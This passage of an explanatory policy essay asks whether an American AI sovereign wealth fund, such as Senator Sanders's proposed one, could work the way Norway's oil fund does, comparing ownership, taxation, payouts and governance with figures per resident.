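The form of democracy may matter too, since Norway has a parliamentary system and the United States a presidential one. Mehlum and colleagues report that a 2008 study by the economists Andersen and Aslaksen found a resource curse in presidential democracies but not in parliamentary ones. According to Torvik, this difference mattered more for growth than whether a country was a democracy at all. One possible explanation is that a parliament can remove a prime minister through a vote of no confidence, so the government has to satisfy a broad range of interests, whereas a special interest can more easily capture a president with a fixed term.

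A second study, *The constitutional channels of the resource curse* (2008), also finds a weaker curse, or none, in parliamentary systems. But it finds the same for majoritarian elections, in which each district elects one member. Norway uses proportional representation, which Mehlum and colleagues count among its advantages. *Constitutions and the resource curse* (2006) finds that the effects of electoral rules are less robust than those of the form of government, so the case for proportional representation is weak.

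The finding about presidents is only a weak reason for concern about the United States. Many presidential democracies are in Latin America, where other parts of their history could explain slow growth. The United States exploited its natural resources intensively in the century after 1850 and became rich. The research also measures growth rather than how governments treat their citizens, and a presidential country could grow quickly with AI while most of its people gained little.

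## Whether an AI wealth fund could work as Norway's does

Several American politicians and AI companies have proposed a public fund that would give citizens a share of AI profits. The most detailed plan, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, would differ from Norway's system in how the state gets, invests and spends the money, and in how it votes as a shareholder.

### The American proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would require large AI companies to hand over half of their stock as a one-time tax. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, estimates that the stock would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. A 5% annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. The release cites Norway and Alaska as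 precedents.

According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies that reached the threshold later would pay the tax then. Any of these companies with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days. A seven-member commission would manage the fund, with no more than four members from one party. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

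OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes it in one line, as a national investment fund through which all citizens would share in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and neither page mentions Norway.

According to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should own part of the AI companies but that he could not support a 50% stake. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a 5% stake in each leading company (recounted in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A later press report alleges that Altman denied the plan in private (cited in Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley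 Socialism*).

The summary of Sanders's bill also claims that Anthropic "similarly proposed" national funds with stakes in AI, which overstates the company's position. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists such funds among nine groups of ideas, mostly from outside researchers, and includes a disclaimer that the ideas do not necessarily represent the company's positions. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) names AI wealth funds only as a possible response to record unemployment in the future, and says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that case. For now it prefers personal investment accounts for all Americans, which could hold AI shares.

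In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax to pay for income support, and also mentions investment accounts. His discussion of economic policy does not mention a wealth fund or Norway, and Anthropic's two documents do not mention Norway either. Those who present Norway as a model for AI are mostly Sanders and outside commentators.

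None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. IANS (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, warned in August that the bill could face constitutional challenges. President Trump has also spoken in favour of public stakes in AI companies, but when TIME asked him about the idea in October, he said only "I might", according to Cameron.

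The idea is more popular with voters. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans agreed that AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*.

### Who owns the resource

The Norwegian state owned the oil before any company found it. Companies needed its permission to drill, and those that disliked the terms could not move the oil field elsewhere. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and can build their next data centre in another country.

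An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, objects to treating AI like oil mainly because AI is not a natural resource and its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. If one company refuses to develop an oil field, the oil is still there for another, but if investors refuse to fund a better AI model, there is nothing to tax.

Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from a common resource, the writing and other work of millions of people. The opening findings of the US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, therefore call AI "a public resource". Leahey, a tax lawyer, extends the comparison by proposing a tax on a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. He bases it on Alaska's tax on the oil that companies extract.

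This is a reasonable argument for giving the public some share of AI profits, but it does not show how large the share should be or resolve the worry about investment. Knowledge also differs from oil because training a model on a book does not use the book up. And much of the knowledge came from people outside the United States, who would have as good a claim to the profits as Americans but would get nothing from Sanders's fund.

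Leahey's tax would also raise far less than he expects. He suggests a rate of millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and predicts that each large model would owe tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At a millionth of a penny, a model with two trillion parameters would owe $20,000.

### Taxing profits or taking shares

Norway can take 78% of oil profits without driving companies away because it also bears most of their losses when a well is dry. Sanders's bill would take half of each company that succeeds and pay nothing towards the losses of those that fail.

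Suppose investors can put $100 million into an AI start-up that has a one-in-four chance of being worth $480 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. Their stake is worth $120 million on average, so they invest. If the state will take half the shares of a successful company, the average falls to $60 million, and they don't invest. But if the state also pays half the cost, they risk $50 million for an average of $60 million, and investing is worthwhile again.

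The levy would do less damage to companies already above the threshold, which have spent much of the money. New investors could still buy newly issued shares at a price that allowed for the state's stake, but they would have to believe that the tax would not be repeated. As a reason for doubt, the Hoover Institution cites Social Security, the US public pension system. In 1935 the United States planned to build up a large reserve for it, and Congress largely abandoned the plan within four years.

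The bill would still tax a company that moved offshore if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. This would make it harder for existing companies to avoid the tax, but would not stop entrepreneurs from founding new ones abroad.

When reporters asked what would happen if AI companies stayed unprofitable, Munis quotes Sanders as saying the public could not lose money: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The Treasury would lose no purchase money if the shares fell, but Americans could still lose if companies invested less. Cameron also expects the shares to lose value as soon as the government takes half of them with the declared aim of being able to slow the companies down, which would make the $7 trillion estimate too high.

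A tax on AI profits, with full deductions for costs, would be closer to Norway's method. The government could put the proceeds into a fund that invests in all kinds of companies. But oil profits come from a particular field, while an AI company can more easily report its profits in a tax haven. One remedy, which Anthropic attributes to the tax expert David Gamage, is to tax companies according to where their customers are.

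### Saving and spending the money

Norway's fund spreads its money across thousands of foreign companies, so a fall in the oil price does not wipe out the savings. Sanders's fund would not be allowed to sell its shares, according to Roll Call, so it would depend on a single industry for as long as it existed. Norway would have taken a similar risk if it had kept all its wealth in Equinor, its state oil company.

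A good argument for taking that risk is that AI shares should gain most if AI profits soar, which is also when many workers might lose their jobs. The fund would then act as a kind of insurance, because people would own part of the industry that replaced them. But this works only if the profits go to companies in the fund. If competition makes AI cheap, or foreign companies win the market, American workers could lose their jobs while the fund gained little.

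The public would also need cash, which the fund could get only from dividends or by selling shares. Cameron points out that technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and that Sanders's 5% payout is about ten times their typical dividend. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Other shareholders own half the stock and would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. At typical dividend rates, the fund would receive about $35 billion a year, or $100 per American.

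The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest in growth. Unlike the commission, Norway's fund can sell shares, though it needs to sell few because its interest and dividends roughly cover what the state withdraws.

A 5% payout is also harder to sustain than Norway's 3%. If a fund earns 3% a year after inflation and pays out 5%, it loses about a third of its purchasing power in 20 years. AI shares may well earn more than 3%, but Sanders's payout is safe only if they do.

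### What each person would get

Norway's wealth comes from large oil revenues shared among only 5.6 million people. The table compares its fund with Sanders's proposal and with the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has saved part of that state's oil income since 1976. The value of Norway's fund is from DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026), and the value of Alaska's is from Schena. The amounts per person are approximate.

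| Fund | Total value | Value per resident | 3% of that, per year | 5% of that, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | $20,000 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Alaska | $91 billion | $120,000 | $3,600 | $6,000 |
| Norway | $2.4 trillion | $430,000 | $13,000 | $21,000 |

To match Norway's fund per person, an American fund would need about $150 trillion, more than 20 times Sanders's estimate.

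Alaska is a closer precedent than Norway for paying people in cash, since Norway spends its money through the state budget. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Schena reports that it peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026. The 2026 dividend is about the same as the $1,000 Sanders promises, although Alaska's fund has six times as much money per person as his would. This is partly because Alaska's fund also helps pay for the state's ordinary budget. Sanders also wants his fund to pay for health care, education and housing, but at its initial size a 5% payout would cover only the $1,000 payments.

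Such a fund also could not replace many lost wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. The full $350 billion payout would equal about 3% of that.

A fund set up now could grow much larger if AI companies do. Anthropic makes this argument for the investment accounts it proposes, which it wants the government to start before job losses are visible so that they have time to grow. But it concedes that such accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that came soon. The same is true of a wealth fund, since it was decades before even Norway's paid for a large part of public spending.

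### Who votes the shares

Norway's fund usually owns a small share of each company and invests for profit. Sanders's commission would start with half of the shares in every large American AI company and use its votes to block decisions it considered harmful. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals can conflict, for example when a company could save money by replacing its staff. Companies also seem unlikely to compete fiercely if the same commission owns half of each.

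Critics disagree about whether the government would interfere too much or too little. The Hoover Institution expects politicians to press the fund to pursue aims other than profit, and notes that even Norway has political disputes over which companies its fund should exclude. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives.

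Prospect raises the opposite worry, that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies. It points out that Norway still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic. On this view, Altman might think 5% of OpenAI was worth giving up if doing so protected the company from strict rules.

Norway reduced this conflict of interest in 1972, when it gave policy, regulation and business to three separate bodies. Sanders's commission would both profit from the AI companies and police them. A closer copy of Norway would have a separate AI regulator and a fund that rarely intervened in companies. That would give up much of what Sanders wants. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI.

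The Hoover Institution recommends Canada's public pension fund as a model of independence. The fund's board, rather than elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy. Changing the law that governs the fund requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, doubts that Washington now has the consensus and discipline to run an AI fund well.

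### Countries without a leading AI company

Most countries have no leading AI company whose shares they could take. They can instead tax AI sales to their own citizens or buy shares on the market. According to Schena, Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that have begun planning AI-focused wealth funds. But buying shares is much less lucrative than owning an oil field. The share price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the buyer gets an unusually high return only if AI companies earn more than expected. A poor country without savings would also have to borrow to buy the shares.

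Norway is in a much better position, because it has already saved its oil money and owns a large stake in AI through the stock market. Shares make up roughly 70% of its fund, and about a third of those are in technology companies, DW reports. These technology shares are worth about $560 billion, or $100,000 per Norwegian. Not all of these companies depend on AI, but the amount per person is five times the value of the AI stock that each American would own through Sanders's fund.

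Jones (2026), in *Norway Should Buy OpenAI*, proposes that Norway's fund buy all of OpenAI and hand its management to an international institution. He trusts Norway to do this because it is a stable democracy with a long record of managing collective wealth. He admits that the fund would have to sell 40% of its investments and violate its mandate, and that the US government would block the purchase. Norway would also be abandoning two of the practices behind its record, spreading the fund's risk and keeping the fund out of foreign policy.

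The Norwegian commentator Haraldsen (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*. He wants the fund to make long-term investments in AI in Norway. He argues that Norway became rich by insisting on building its own oil industry, even when this looked technically impossible. For example, in the early 1970s engineers could not lay or repair pipelines across the deep trench off the Norwegian coast, but Norway brought gas ashore across it in the 1980s.

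Haraldsen is right that Norway's success involved industrial policy as well as saving. But his plan would weaken the protection against Dutch disease that Norway gets by investing the fund only abroad. The Storting can already pay for AI research through the budget, where research has to compete with hospitals and schools for money.

The fund's large holdings also make Norway vulnerable to a crash. In August 2026 its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, warned that a massive loss in an extreme market collapse was "not completely improbable". The fund's managers have estimated that a fall in AI stocks could reduce its value by about 18%, according to an expert quoted by DW. That would be roughly $430 billion, or about six years of oil and gas income at the 2026 level. Haraldsen puts the possible loss at up to 30%.

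Norway can do little to avoid this risk under its current rules, which tie the fund to its benchmark index and prevent it from holding large amounts of cash. Karin Thorburn, a finance professor quoted by DW, defends these rules on the grounds that managers who bet against the market are as likely to be wrong as right.

An 18% loss would reduce Norway's fund from NOK 22,014 billion, its value at the end of September 2026, to about NOK 18,050 billion. The NOK 615.8 billion that Norway plans to spend in 2027 would then be 3.4% of the fund, above the 3% guideline, and after a 30% loss it would be 4%. The fiscal rule would let the government adjust spending over several years. A fund that held only AI stocks would probably fall much further, and Americans who relied on its dividends could lose most of that income in one year.
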